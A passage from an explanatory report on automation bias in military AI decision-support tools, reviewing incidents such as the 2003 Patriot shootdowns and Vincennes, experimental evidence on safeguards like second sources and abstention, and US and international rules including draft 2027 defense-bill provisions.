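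American intelligence in 1984 would have benefited from such help, since the agencies dismissed Soviet fear as propaganda. A tool could have set out the case that the fear was real and prompted analysts to consider what would follow if they were wrong. But the agencies already had much of the evidence, and the board thought they had explained it away. A thought experiment can't show whether they would have treated a computer's suggestion differently.

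In nuclear command, better information could reduce the pressure to act quickly. Benjamin Zala, another of the Australian project's researchers, suggests that AI could make a country more confident that its nuclear weapons would survive an attack. A leader with that confidence has less to lose by waiting to see whether a warning is false. Zala also sees risks in using AI for early warning, even when a person makes the final decision.

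However, accurate information reassures leaders only if the facts are reassuring. Soviet intelligence learned from an American spy ring how well the US Navy could track Soviet submarines. This was true, and it gave Soviet leaders good reason to fear that their weapons would not survive. AI that helped one country protect its submarines might also help it find its rival's, which would reassure the first country and alarm the second.

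The best evidence for optimism is that leaders have been cautious. In July 1981, two months after ordering the search for signs of an attack, Andropov told the head of the Stasi that the United States was "not willing to start a war". The Politburo did not attack even when it saw the Soviet score fall to within five points of the danger line. When no American attack came, the KGB gradually lost interest. The board reports that a senior officer in Moscow answered with "a strong Russian expletive" when a colleague visiting from London tried to discuss VRYAN in January 1985.

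A false belief about danger can even make leaders more careful. President Reagan came to think that Soviet leaders had truly feared an American attack in 1983. According to Torigian, this was partly why he sought a more stable relationship with Moscow. If Miles is right, though, the war scare that worried Reagan never happened.

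## Which safeguards have worked?

The safeguard with the best record is a second, independent source of evidence. Officers used one to expose the American nuclear false alarms of 1979 and 1980. Giving people time to consult such a source, and permission to wait for it, has also stopped errors. The explanations that many AI tools attach to their advice have a much poorer record. In several experiments, they made people trust wrong advice more.

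The evidence for all of these safeguards is uneven. Accidents and near misses involve real weapons, but nobody can rerun them without the safeguard. Experiments allow that comparison, but most tested doctors, students or online volunteers who faced no enemy.

### A second source of evidence

A second source of warning data helps because it can fail for different reasons from the first. In 1979, data from a training exercise made missiles appear on NORAD's screens, but it did not affect the satellites that detect the heat of rockets.

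Suppose that three people or programs check a tool's output, and that each misses 10 per cent of its errors. If their misses are independent, the share of errors that gets past all three is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001,

or 0.1 per cent. Now suppose that 5 per cent of the errors come from an out-of-date map that all three checkers also use, so that these errors fool everyone. The checkers still miss one in a thousand of the rest, and the total becomes

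0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 ≈ 0.051,

or about 5.1 per cent, some fifty times as many. A fourth checker with the same map would reduce this only to 5.0 per cent. Giving one of the original three a new map would reduce it to about 0.6 per cent, because that person would catch nine in ten of the map errors.

Extra checks also block some genuine warnings. If three checkers each independently reject 10 per cent of genuine warnings, and all three must agree before anyone acts, the commander loses 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 per cent, of them. That loss may be acceptable when deciding whether to board a ship, but it is hardly acceptable in missile defence.

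Agreement between the Patriot batteries in 2003 may have been even weaker evidence of a missile than it seemed. Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, writes that Patriot radars close together could produce false missile tracks when they followed the same aircraft. If that happened on the night Nathan White died, the extra radars helped produce the false track they seemed to confirm.

People and machines can also make the same mistakes without sharing any equipment, because the same cases are hard for both. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed more than 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting faked videos. The AI was right in 77 per cent of cases. The paper's figures imply that people's own answers were right about 73 per cent of the time when the AI was right, but only about 57 per cent of the time when the AI was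 wrong. The person and the AI were both wrong in roughly 10 per cent of cases, compared with 7 per cent if their errors had been independent.

Two AI models are likely to share errors if they learned from similar text and read the same documents. A second model might well catch a number that the first had misread. But if both had read only the official record of the Minab school, the second would have agreed that the school was a military site. An AI checker is more useful when it has different evidence, such as a new satellite image or a business directory. Using another company's model is a weaker precaution, because a false document can mislead any model that reads it.

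Before relying on a second model to check the first, a military could test how often both miss the same errors. It could give both models a thousand cases, each containing one known error, and count the errors that both missed. If each model missed 100 and their misses were independent, they would both miss about 10 of the same errors. If they both missed the same 60, the second model would catch only 40 of the 100 errors the first missed, rather than the 90 its own error rate suggested.

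### Why approval by a person is weak protection

A human in the loop counts as a second source only if that person has some information that did not come from the machine. Suppose a system shows an officer 100 "hostile" symbols, 30 of them false, and the symbol looks the same for a missile and a friendly jet. An officer who has no other information and approves nine in ten will approve about 63 real threats and 27 false ones. False ones make up 30 per cent of the approved targets, the same share as before the review. A more cautious officer would approve fewer attacks, but the same share of them would be mistakes.

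To catch a system's mistake, an officer needs another fact, such as a flight schedule, a radio call or the object's speed. General knowledge can also help, as it helped Stanislav Petrov doubt a satellite warning of a missile attack in 1983.

Kahn says putting a human in the loop can create "a false sense of security". An inattentive person provides only what a speaker quoted by Breaking Defense called "the illusion of human judgment". But even an attentive person can do little if every fact on the screen comes from the same faulty track.

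### Time and authority to wait

A second source helps only if there is time to consult it before acting. In 2026, officials had time to re-examine the false report about the Chinese ship before anyone boarded it. The crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to act, and the Army had trained them not to wait.

Time also affects how much people rely on advice. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed 35 experiments with almost 20,000 participants in total, though only five concerned national security. In one of the 35, Cao and colleagues (2023) found that an AI's suggestion had more influence when people had less time to decide after seeing it. People who had longer to study the problem beforehand relied more on their own judgement. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, pathologists moved on average about halfway from their first estimate towards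 the AI's, and they moved further under time pressure.

Advice may also make people forget that they can wait. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants could decline to answer. About 35 per cent did so without advice, but only 1 per cent did when an AI advised them. Paying people for correct answers raised the second figure to just 7 per cent. An officer who would have said "we can't tell yet" might stop considering that answer once a tool offers a definite one.

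Officers need explicit authority to wait, as well as enough time to do so. The officers on duty in June 1980 did not feel they had that authority. Waiting fails as a safeguard when the threat arrives before officers can get an answer. After the Air Force made Patriot crews ask permission before firing, the crews shot down no further friendly aircraft, but they could no longer have stopped most ballistic missiles.

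### Keeping the machine from firing by default

Designers can build a system that does nothing until a person consents. Some Patriot units tried to do this in 2003 by keeping their launchers in standby. According to Hawley, this failed on the night White died, when an order to ready the launchers let the system fire by itself.

Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) describes the replacement setting, Weapon Safe. The launchers stay ready, but an operator must explicitly consent before the system engages a track, so an order to ready the launchers would no longer cause them to fire.

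Weapon Safe prevents unintended launches, but it doesn't stop a crew from approving a launch because they believe a wrong symbol. In at least one of the 2003 shootdowns, a person confirmed the engagement. Hawley cites no case in which Weapon Safe has stopped a mistaken shot, so the argument for it rests mainly on how White died.

### How the Army ran Patriot and the Navy ran Aegis

The same automation can be more or less dangerous depending on how an organisation uses it. In a 2024 paper on automation bias, Kahn and colleagues compared the Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis, which offers similar levels of automation. An Aegis crew switch on sets of rules called doctrines, while a Patriot crew choose a mode.

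| What the software does | Aegis | Patriot |
|---|---|---|
| Tracks objects, while the crew identify them | Manual identification | Manual identification |
| Identifies objects | Separate doctrines for querying IFF, assigning identities and removing false tracks | Automatic identification mode |
| Picks out threats for the crew to engage | "Auto SM" doctrine | Semi-automatic engagement mode |
| Fires unless the crew stop it | "Auto-Special" doctrine | Automatic engagement mode |

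The Army's 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default, on the grounds that crews would have very little time to decide whether to fire at a ballistic missile. Rote training and the system's success in 1991 also encouraged crews to trust it.

The Navy tended to rely on people to identify aircraft. Several qualified officers and sailors take part, and they can identify an aircraft by hand even when the system is in an automatic mode. A 1991 training manual told sailors that their training would never end. It also warned that identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment might be faulty and told crews to send as many aircraft as possible to look at a contact that did not reply.

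Kahn and colleagues conclude that each approach has its own risks, and they use the Vincennes case to show that the Navy's approach can fail too. They overstate Aegis's role when they write that it had identified Flight 655 as a civilian aircraft, because it could not recognise types of aircraft. The Navy's reliance on people failed because no senior officer checked the altitude on Aegis, and nobody had good enough information from other sources to identify the aircraft.

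The 1991 manual is also weaker evidence than it seems. It came out three years after the Vincennes shootdown, so it can't show how the Navy trained that crew. The same passage says that if time is short and a contact does not give the correct IFF reply, the crew must assume it is an enemy. In December 2024, a month after the comparison appeared, the Gettysburg's crew made almost the same inference about their own side's jets while their IFF was failing. The manual was 33 years old by then and may not have influenced them. Even so, a general warning that equipment can fail is no substitute for telling the watch when it has failed.

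The comparison can't establish which service's approach is safer. Patriot crews had to stop ballistic missiles with two operators in a van, while a cruiser has a room full of people. Nobody has counted how many friendly or civilian aircraft each system tracked without incident. The two records suggest opposite remedies, since the Patriot crews needed information from outside their system, while Rogers needed to look at the information his system already had.

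### Training in how the tool fails

People who know how a tool fails can better judge when to check other sources. After 2003, Hawley's team built a trial course for Patriot crews, with skilled soldiers as instructors and repeated practice on difficult situations instead of drills. He reports that it went well but gives no error rates, and he was assessing his own team's course. The Army let units buy the extra training equipment but did not adopt the new way of teaching. It also kept moving soldiers to other jobs, although becoming even competent takes several years of full-time work.

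Expertise partly protects people from following wrong AI advice. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), whose study Romeo and Conti summarise, tested 27 radiologists reading mammograms. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82 to 46 per cent among the most experienced. The most experienced group was therefore right more than twice as often as the inexperienced group, but still wrong more than half the time.

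Nourani and colleagues (2022) found that people who saw a system's strengths first relied on it more and made more errors, while those who saw its weaknesses first made fewer errors but underrated it. A good training course would presumably show both early on. Kupfer and colleagues (2023) found that people choosing job candidates checked an AI's advice more thoroughly after learning about its possible errors. Stressing participants' responsibility for the result made no significant difference, which is discouraging for militaries that hope to prevent mistakes mainly by holding someone accountable.

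### Showing trend, source and uncertainty

In the mid-1970s Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, which built Aegis, argued that the system should show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. He had served in the Vietnam War on ships that carried its forerunners. He told Ding that he ended up "literally screaming" at his boss. RCA left the feature out, and more than a decade later the crew of the Vincennes had to work out an aircraft's altitude trend in their heads.

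A good display makes the right check almost effortless. An arrow showing whether the altitude was rising or falling might have saved Flight 655, though nobody can be sure, because the officer who mattered most did not look at his console. A date beside the Minab record would have shown reviewers how old it was. A large "IFF unreliable" notice on the Gettysburg's screens would have warned the new watch not to draw conclusions from the lack of a reply.

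More information does not always help operators. In 2009, ice caused an Air France jet's autopilot to switch off over the Atlantic. The crew then stalled the aircraft and failed to recognise the stall among many other alerts. Tesla added stronger warnings to two million cars in December 2023 to keep drivers attentive, and four months later American regulators opened an investigation into whether the change had worked.

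Less evidence exists on whether it helps to show users how uncertain a system is. Many researchers recommend it, including several whose work *Confirmation bias* (2025) reviews. But when Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested it, people relied on wrong advice more than with designs that made them stop and think.

### Testing with operators

Ding argues that the faults in the Aegis display and in Patriot had a common cause, the way the military buys software. Under the "waterfall" method, officials fix the requirements at the start, a contractor builds the system, and its users try it only near the end. By then major changes are slow and expensive. Jaffe recalled that the Navy responded to the Aegis requirements with a single meeting of a few hours.

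Late tests can find a fault that nobody then corrects, as happened with Patriot's misclassified tracks. In 1991, a Patriot battery in Saudi Arabia failed to intercept a Scud that killed 28 American soldiers, because the battery's software lost precision after running for a long time. Specialists knew about the problem and had written a correction, but had not treated it as urgent because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long.

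In 2017, the crew of the destroyer USS John S. McCain became confused about which station controlled the steering and engines, and the ship collided with a tanker, killing ten sailors. Sailors had been disabling the touch screens to avoid turning the rudder by accident. The Navy surveyed its crews only after the collision and found that they overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls.

Ding's example of success is Kessel Run, an Air Force software unit that develops programs in short cycles with their users. During the evacuation of Kabul in 2021, the unit's flight-planning tool had trouble handling the number of flights. Its engineers made several repairs within 12 hours, using reports from the staff running the airlift.

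That evidence comes from one 17-day operation, and an error in planning flights is easier to survive than misidentifying a missile. Ding chose three failures and one success, so his cases can't show how often the older method produces safe software. He also doubts that continual updates would suit nuclear command. His account is most convincing about faults that users had already found, such as those in the McCain's touch screens.

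*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report from the advocacy group ARI, argues that the military should certify systems before awarding contracts, because the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in the field. Early certification makes sense, but Weapon Safe shows that changes made after fielding can also matter. CSET recommends examinations for operators, regular certification of the units that use AI, and an officer in each unit who records its errors. With such records, the warning about false missile tracks might have reached Kuwait from Jordan in 2003.

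### Recording a judgement before the advice appears

People who write down an answer before seeing an AI's suggestion have to change it openly to follow the AI's advice. Buçinca and colleagues tested this arrangement and two others with 199 people choosing substitutes for ingredients in meals. Some participants had to answer first, some had to wait for the suggestion, and some had to ask for it. Under all three arrangements, participants relied less on wrong advice than when the AI's advice simply came with an explanation, but they liked the arrangements less because they took more effort.

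The method doesn't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three measures of this sort failed to reduce bias in judging whether psychiatric patients might become violent. The measures did especially little for participants who don't enjoy hard thinking. In tests with doctors, Cabitza and colleagues (2023) also found that people may trust an AI too much when it agrees with their first answer, even though both could be wrong.

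Berger and colleagues tested a method in which the people judging never see the AI's answer. A person and the AI decide separately. If they agree, their answer stands; otherwise, a second person breaks the tie. The method beat ordinary AI advice in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall, but it needed the second person in 22 to 49 per cent of cases.

| When the person and the AI disagreed | Person sees the AI's advice | Second person breaks the tie |
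|---|---|---|
| AI right: people sided with it | 34% | 71% |
| AI wrong: people rejected it | 80% | 47% |

The tie-break did better overall because the AI was usually right, but when the AI was wrong, the tie-break did about 12 points worse than ordinary advice. That trade-off may be acceptable for a medical scan. For a missile warning, it would be safer to treat any disagreement as a reason to look for more evidence, since a majority vote could override one person's correct doubt and lead to a launch.

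Writing down an answer before seeing the software's is practical when people have some time. An analyst could describe a building from a recent image before the software shows its label, but a Patriot crew facing a ballistic missile would not have time to do the same for every track.

### Tools that abstain when unsure

A tool that declines to answer hard questions should have a lower error rate on the questions it does answer. Suppose it would get 10 of 100 questions wrong, and 7 of those errors are among the 20 questions it is least sure about. If it abstains on those 20, its error rate falls from 10 per cent to just under 4 per cent (3 in 80), but somebody must then deal with the 20 without it.

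Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, tested how an AI's abstaining on some decisions affects whether people accept its advice on others. Each of the 455 participants made eight personal finance decisions, answering each one before seeing the AI's recommendation. One group always received advice, while the other saw "No advice available" on two randomly chosen decisions. Everyone received advice on the last two decisions, and the researchers counted how often people switched to it.

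| Participants | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Rated themselves as expert (115 people) | 38.2% accepted | 53.3% accepted |
| Others (340 people) | 73.4% accepted | 68.1% accepted |

The difference between the two groups was statistically significant (p = 0.016), but the fall among non-experts alone was not. Wolczynski and colleagues think constant advice wears experts down because they have to keep weighing it against their own opinion.

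The AI's advice was always correct, so the experiment tested whether participants would accept advice, not whether they could catch errors. If the last two recommendations had been wrong, the same willingness to listen could have done harm. Participants were also told that the AI would advise them when its input was likely to be beneficial, which may have made each recommendation look like a high-confidence one. A confident senior officer might respond the same way to a targeting tool that seldom offers advice.

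Abstention can also cause errors of omission. If a warning system shows nothing when its confidence is low, the crew will probably take the blank screen as an all-clear. The system needs to show that it reached no conclusion, and preferably why.

### Explanations

Romeo and Conti found that explanations, which are meant to show people where a machine's reasoning went wrong, often make a system more acceptable to its users without making their decisions more accurate. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues (2023), for instance, gave radiologists heat maps that highlighted the parts of a mammogram behind the AI's suggestion. The maps helped when the AI was right, but when it was wrong, radiologists tended to concentrate on the highlighted areas and diagnose disease that was not there.

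Changing the length of the explanations that accompany a system's advice has not made them a reliable safeguard. Very simple explanations misled psychiatrists choosing antidepressants, while complex ones gave people selecting job candidates more to process and made the advice harder to judge. Berger and colleagues found that expert dermatologists were no more accurate when the advice came with an explanation than when it did not.

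Explanations help when they make an answer easy to check. In experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), 731 people solved mazes with an AI's help. Explanations reduced reliance on wrong answers only when checking the explanation took less effort than solving the maze. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) reports that transparent AI help worked particularly well when medical staff used it as a final quality check on their own work.

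An explanation is useful to a commander when it points to evidence that someone can examine, such as a dated photograph of the building. A paragraph of plausible reasons from a language model is much harder to check, and may only make a wrong target seem better supported.

Several of these safeguards have no well-documented success in a real military incident, so the table includes experiments where those are the best evidence.

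| Safeguard | Case where it caught an error | Case where it was absent or failed |
|---|---|---|
| Independent second source | NORAD, 1979 and 1980: satellites and radars showed no attack | White's F/A-18, 2003: similar batteries confirmed one another's error |
| Time and authority to wait | Chinese ship, 2026: officials re-examined the report before boarding | Tornado, 2003: about a minute, and a crew trained not to wait |
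| No firing by default | None documented | White's F/A-18, 2003: by Hawley's account, a "ready" launcher fired automatically |
| Knowledge of how the tool fails | Petrov, 1983: he knew the warning system had flaws | Patriot, 2003: crews had learned to trust the system without question |
| Display of trend, source and uncertainty | None documented | Vincennes, 1988: no sign of whether the aircraft was climbing |
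| Testing with operators | Kabul airlift, 2021: engineers repaired planning software within 12 hours | McCain, 2017: the Navy asked crews about the controls only after the collision |
| Own judgement recorded first | Experiment on choosing ingredients: less reliance on wrong advice | Experiment on psychiatric risk: three versions had no effect |
| Abstaining when unsure | None documented; the experiment on financial decisions used only correct advice | Gettysburg, 2024: IFF failed and the new watch did not know |
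| Explanations | Maze experiments: helped when checking was easy | Mammogram experiment: heat maps encouraged false diagnoses |

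## What do laws and military rules require of decision-support systems?

The main American policy on autonomous weapons does not cover software that only gives advice. A commander who acts on the advice must still obey the law of armed conflict, which requires attackers to do what they feasibly can to check a target. Congress worked on rules for the software itself in 2026 but had apparently not finished them by mid-November.

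### Directive 3000.09

Pentagon Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow people to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) explain in *The NDAA* that a person can do this without controlling the weapon manually, by assessing the surroundings, deciding to deploy the weapon and then leaving it to operate alone. Senior officials normally have to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before its use in operations, unless the deputy defence secretary waives the reviews for an urgent military need.

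The directive covers target-identification software inside a weapon system such as Patriot, as part of the weapon, but not software that does the same job in a headquarters. Suppose an image program mistakes a timber lorry for a missile launcher. The directive applies if the program is in a drone that then attacks by itself, but it doesn't apply to the program if the same mistake puts the lorry on a list and an officer then orders a strike.

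Rosen and Anderson-Samways blame this gap on the flawed assumption that advice leaves human judgement intact because a person still makes the decision. They argue that the system has already narrowed the decision by the time a person sees it. They want the Pentagon to extend the directive so that one named person answers for each engagement in which AI proposed the target or recommended lethal force. Operators would have to review every AI-generated target at each stage, and the software would have to keep readable records of its reasoning. Lawyers would review these tools as a "means or method of warfare", which they already do for weapons.

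Command responsibility, state responsibility and individual criminal responsibility apply whether or not a commander used AI, as Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) points out, although the article favours more regulation. These rules establish who must answer for a strike. But holding a commander responsible afterwards is no substitute for testing the tool beforehand, and command responsibility does not require anyone to test a program that ranks targets.

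The defence act for fiscal year 2026 requires a Pentagon team to write a standard framework for assessing AI models by June 2027. The Pentagon must then assess its major AI systems by January 2028. Basumallik and colleagues note that "major" means at least 500 users a year. Maven should easily qualify. But a tool that forty people use to plan nuclear strikes would not, because the definition doesn't consider how serious a system's mistakes might be.

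The 2023 directive may also have been replaced by now, because on 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered Defence Secretary Hegseth to update it within 90 days, by 3 September. Trump called for AI systems that respect the chain of command, but a revision could meet that requirement without covering the advice that AI systems give. In his AI memorandum in January, Hegseth declared that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

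### What must a commander check?

Under a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, people who plan or decide on an attack must do "everything feasible" to verify that the target is military. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an opinion article, notes that commanders must also cancel or suspend an attack when it becomes clear that the target is not military. They may not attack even a military target if they expect the civilian harm to be excessive compared with the military advantage.

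"Feasible" usually means practicable in the circumstances at the time, including the military circumstances. Suppose a tool nominates a warehouse as a target with 92 per cent confidence, based on a six-year-old record. If the officer has an hour and a drone overhead, a fresh look at the warehouse is feasible, and the score does not justify skipping it. If rockets are being launched from the roof at friendly troops, the officer may only have time to look at the screen for a few seconds.

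Feasibility is harder to judge when the headquarters has chosen the pace itself. A staff that decides to strike 1,000 targets in a day may have no time to check each one carefully. If the strikes didn't have to happen that day, it seems wrong to accept the schedule as an excuse for checking less carefully. But commanders could answer that surprise mattered and that more people would have died in a slower campaign, and the protocol sets no minimum time per target.

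The law judges commanders by the information reasonably available to them, so an honest and reasonable mistake may not be a violation even if civilians die. Whether a mistake was reasonable can therefore depend on what the commander had learned about a tool's failures. Just Security cites reports that commanders bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence before the strike on the school in Minab. If they did, they could hardly argue that further checks were not feasible. Their position would be stronger if the analyst's note never reached them, as in the Los Angeles Times account.

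A separate body of law governs the decision to go to war. In Erskine's report, Ashley Deeks argues that a state that uses force because of an AI error has probably broken international law, unless its mistake was honest and objectively reasonable or it has another recognised excuse. She says this law is still developing. She advises Australia's defence department to state publicly what standard of care it thinks applies, and to write contracts that let it see a system's data, training and limits. Without that access, a government would struggle to show that its trust in the system was reasonable.

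### International declarations

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, is the best-known international text that mentions automation bias. It covers military AI generally, including decision support. States that endorse it agree to train the people who use or approve these systems to understand the systems' limits and "mitigate the risk of automation bias". More than fifty states have endorsed it, but it is not legally binding, and a state could nominally meet the training commitment with a short course.

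United Nations talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons could in principle produce a binding treaty. Negotiators' drafts describe these weapons as systems that can identify or select a target and attack it without human intervention, so a treaty on those terms would not cover a tool that only makes recommendations. The talks also work by consensus, so one government can block an agreement.

In December 2024, in resolution 79/239, the UN General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect views on military AI other than autonomous weapons, including uses that the Geneva talks leave out. The resolution doesn't oblige states to change how they use decision-support systems. Erskine's report, written in response to the resolution, lists automation bias as one of four main problems with using AI in decisions to go to war.

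The European Union's AI Act of 2024 includes a binding rule on automation bias. The people who oversee a high-risk system, such as a bank's credit-scoring program, must be able to stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on it, particularly when it gives information or recommendations for a human decision. The act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so the rule does not cover an army's targeting software.

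NATO, which bought its own version of Maven in 2025, has general principles for AI. In 2021 its members agreed that their AI should be lawful, traceable, reliable and appropriately understandable, among other things. These principles cover systems that give advice, but each government decides what counts as understandable enough.

### Who decides, and who informs the decision?

In November 2024 presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This public agreement was useful, but it was a political statement, not a treaty, and it included no way to check what either country does.

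The two governments' statement does not cover the advice given to the human who decides. If software mistook a satellite launch for an attack, a second program offered the president three ways to retaliate, and the president picked one, both governments could say that they had kept to the statement because a person made the decision.

An earlier American text, the first version of the Political Declaration from February 2023, went further. It called for human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear weapons. The version published that November left this out. The requirement would have been hard to apply, because missile warning already depended on computers.

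In Erskine's report, Benjamin Zala recommends limiting what governments use AI-assisted warning data for, giving priority to tasks such as working out evasive manoeuvres during an attack or verifying arms-control agreements. He also wants assessments of AI risk to cover early warning as well as launch orders. A leader who has seen an AI-assisted warning can't easily ignore it when deciding whether to retaliate.

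### The bills in Congress

Congress sets much of US military policy through the annual National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). The House passed its version for fiscal year 2027 by 216 votes to 212, according to *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill* (Williams, 2026). The Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another version in June by 18 votes to 9 (Small Wars Journal, 2026).

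In early October, the House and Senate were trying to reconcile their versions of the act, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). In mid-November, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* still referred to the act by its Senate bill number. Just Security expected the final votes in December or January. The AI provisions could be changed or dropped before then.

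| | House version | Senate committee version |
|---|---|---|
| Tools covered | AI that supports, recommends or materially influences decisions on using force | Autonomous weapons and military AI used in targeting |
| Human role | Pentagon must set rules that preserve human command responsibility | Commanders must be able to supervise, intervene in or end the use of force |
| Testing and training | Pentagon must set requirements | Tests in realistic conditions; training in how to question and override the system |
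| Records of failures | Programme for reporting incidents and vulnerabilities | Repository of incidents |
| Level of detail | Pentagon writes most of the policy, within a year | Congress writes much of it into law |

The House version deals with advice more directly, naming operational planning, target development, the choice of weapons and engagement recommendations, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington research centre, called this a "big change". But the rule covers systems "intended" to support or influence such decisions, so a general chatbot, like the one that may have produced the false report about the Chinese ship, might fall outside it because nobody bought it for that purpose.

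The Senate version is stricter but fits decision-support systems less well. It defines human responsibility to include the ability to "supervise, intervene in, or terminate the use of force by the system". That makes sense for a drone, but a program that ranks targets doesn't use force, so an officer could have full power to stop the strike and still not know that the target record was out of date. The bill also requires commanders to understand the "operational context", which might help if the Pentagon interprets it to include the age and source of the data.

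Some separate Senate bills contain provisions that suit decision-support systems better. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill would send uncertain or unusual outputs to a person for additional review, and Senator Adam Schiff's would require testing in places with a realistic civilian presence. Just Security's main criticism is that none of the proposals specifies how much time, information and independence a reviewer needs. They also do little about the pace of AI-assisted campaigns or AI's role in the early stages of choosing targets.

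### Should the law set a minimum of human involvement?

Jack Shanahan, the first head of Project Maven, said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lawmakers Eye Four-Star Command for Unmanned, Autonomous Systems* that after 36 years in uniform he understood the wish to be left alone, but that the Pentagon's own policies were not enough and legislation was needed too. A defence secretary can rewrite a directive but needs Congress to repeal a law. Clark says that conventional planning brings together many specialists who check one another's work. A tool that replaces some of them may remove those checks without anyone deciding to.

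The main argument against a statute is that it could keep restrictions in place after the technology has improved. Retired Lieutenant General Bill Bender, a former chief information officer of the Air Force, supports oversight but worries about whether the rules could be loosened in time. Paul Scharre, a researcher on autonomous weapons, prefers a general framework that leaves the Pentagon room to adapt. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that a detailed law could be written to expire after a year or two, which would force Congress to review it. That seems a reasonable answer to Bender's concern, though a divided Congress might let a useful rule lapse.

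ARI has proposed giving a person at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous system uses lethal force, with waivers for commanders and exemptions for urgent defence. It argues that people can't form even a basic picture of a situation in less than about three seconds and gain little from having more than about seven. Part of its evidence comes from a laboratory study in which drivers had to understand a road, which is a different task from deciding whether a building is a barracks.

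A five-second delay would at least prevent a system from firing before anyone could react, though ARI acknowledges that it would not guarantee meaningful oversight. Applied to target lists, the rule would be almost useless, because one officer could approve 720 targets an hour and still comply. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute, so they would have complied too. When a system gives advice, requiring its users to consult a second source would probably help more than a delay.

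The opinion article mentioned above proposes that credible evidence of grave civilian harm should automatically suspend the AI system in comparable missions, start an independent review and oblige the Pentagon to explain publicly what part the system had played. The ICRC has similarly recommended retesting or suspending systems when doubts arise about their reliability or legality. An enemy might invent civilian deaths to get a useful tool switched off, so the success of the article's proposal would depend heavily on who judged the evidence and how quickly. The Pentagon would also need to keep records of which strikes used AI.
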